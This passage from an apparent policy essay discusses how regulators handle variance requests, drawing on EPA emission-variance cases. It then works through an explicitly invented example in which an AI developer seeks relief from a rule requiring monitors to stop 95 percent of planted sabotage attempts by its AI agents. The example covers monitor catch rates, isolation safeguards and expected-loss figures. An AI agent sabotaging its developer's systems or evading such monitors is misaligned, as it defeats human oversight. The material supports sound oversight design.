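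A duty to do research prevents the developer from just waiting for the variance to end or for someone else to solve the problem. Spending is a poor measure of effort. Chrysler's spending looked low beside Ford's, but was about equal to American Motors' once Ruckelshaus allowed for market share. The regulator should instead name the methods the developer must try and set dates for reporting the results, including failures. The regulator might pick the wrong methods, and Ruckelshaus complained that all the applicants had been slow to look beyond the conventional engine, so a developer should be free to replace a method if it explains why another is more promising.

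Penalties for false statements are necessary because the developer supplies most of the evidence. If the penalties are too broad, the developer's lawyers will remove useful estimates from the application. The penalties should cover statements the developer knew were false and facts it deliberately left out, but not forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

An agency with few engineers would do better to investigate a random sample of claims thoroughly than to check the arithmetic in all of them, and it could charge application fees to pay for the work. It also needs a rule for when it misses its own deadline. Automatic approval would reward developers for flooding the agency with applications, and honest firms would suffer for its lack of staff if refusal were automatic. It would be fairer to make the substitute safeguards compulsory from the day a developer applies, and to let the developer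 continue on those terms until the agency decides.

### When the complaint is about rivals

A developer should rarely get a variance just because it says it cannot act alone. International Harvester asked for a suspension covering only its own vehicles, and the D.C. Circuit refused. The EPA had pointed out that such a suspension would let the company sell cheaper and probably better-performing vehicles than competitors that had paid for emission controls. The court instead held that the limits did not apply to any company's light trucks, because Congress had meant them for passenger cars.

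Most claims that a safety measure would put a developer at a competitive disadvantage no longer apply if the rule binds all its competitors. If they all need more time, the regulator can postpone the deadline for everyone. The rule can also cover foreign developers that sell in the country, as the EPA's limits covered Honda and Toyo Kogyo, but only an agreement between governments could cover what those developers do for customers elsewhere.

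### One application, from filing to decision

The rule, company and numbers in this example are invented. From January 1, 2028, a developer must use a second AI system, called a monitor, to check its AI agents' actions on the company's own computers before they take effect. The monitor must stop at least 95 percent of the sabotage attempts that testers plant.

On April 1, 2027, a developer applies for a two-year variance covering all its agents. It says its best monitor stops only 81 percent of attempts, that rivals would overtake it if it complied, and that it might have to close its research division. The regulator returns the application because it does not list the methods the developer tried. Three weeks later, the developer files again with a log of five methods, their costs and all results, including failed runs. The log shows that the 81 percent figure came from research agents, which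 work on one problem for days. The regulator publishes a summary, asks for comments, and orders interim safeguards for those agents.

It rejects the competitive argument because the rule applies to every developer that sells in the country. It treats the threat to close the research division as a claim about cost and asks for figures. The figures show that stopping the research agents for a year would cost $30 million, a serious loss but not enough to close the division.

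The regulator then appoints testers, who plant 1,000 new sabotage attempts. The monitor stops 97 percent of the attempts made during ordinary coding work (776 of 800) and 80 percent of those made during long research projects (160 of 200). The second figure has a margin of error of five or six points, which still leaves it far below 95 percent. The claim is therefore true only for the research agents.

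A rival comments that its monitor stops 96 percent of attempts by research agents because it reads a running summary of the whole project. The rival's projects last hours, so nobody knows whether the method would work on projects that last days. The regulator estimates a 0.3 probability that the developer could comply by January.

If the developer could comply and the regulator excuses it anyway, the expected harm over the year is $120 million (*H*). If the developer could not comply and the regulator insists, it loses $30 million by stopping the research agents (*K*). The regulator could instead let those agents run only on computers cut off from the internet and the company's live systems, with a person approving anything that leaves. That would cost $5 million and reduce *H* to $30 million.

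| Decision on the research agents | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Enforce the rule | 0.7 × $30 million = $21 million |
| Exempt them | 0.3 × $120 million = $36 million |
| Grant a variance with isolated computers | 0.3 × $30 million + $5 million = $14 million |

If only the first two options were available, the regulator should enforce the rule. The isolated computers make a variance the better choice if they bring *H* below about $53 million. The testers therefore try to extract data from the computers, but they do not succeed.

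At the end of July the regulator publishes a draft decision for the developer to comment on. It issues the final decision on August 31, four months before the rule takes effect. It refuses a variance for the coding agents but grants one for the research agents, which must stay on the isolated computers. The variance lasts 12 months instead of the 24 the developer wanted. The developer has 90 days to try its rival's method and report every result, and the testers will return in June. The developer must also pay the $4 million it saves by not running a full monitor on the research agents, and that money covers the testing. The published reasons include the test scores but not the signs of sabotage that the monitor looks for.

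The developer pays no penalty for its first application, because it corrected the misleading figure before anyone relied on it. If the testers later find that the developer hid a successful run, it will lose the variance and pay several times what it saved. Otherwise the variance ends on December 31, 2028. The developer must then switch off the research agents unless the monitor stops 95 percent of their attempts or the developer has won a new variance with new evidence.
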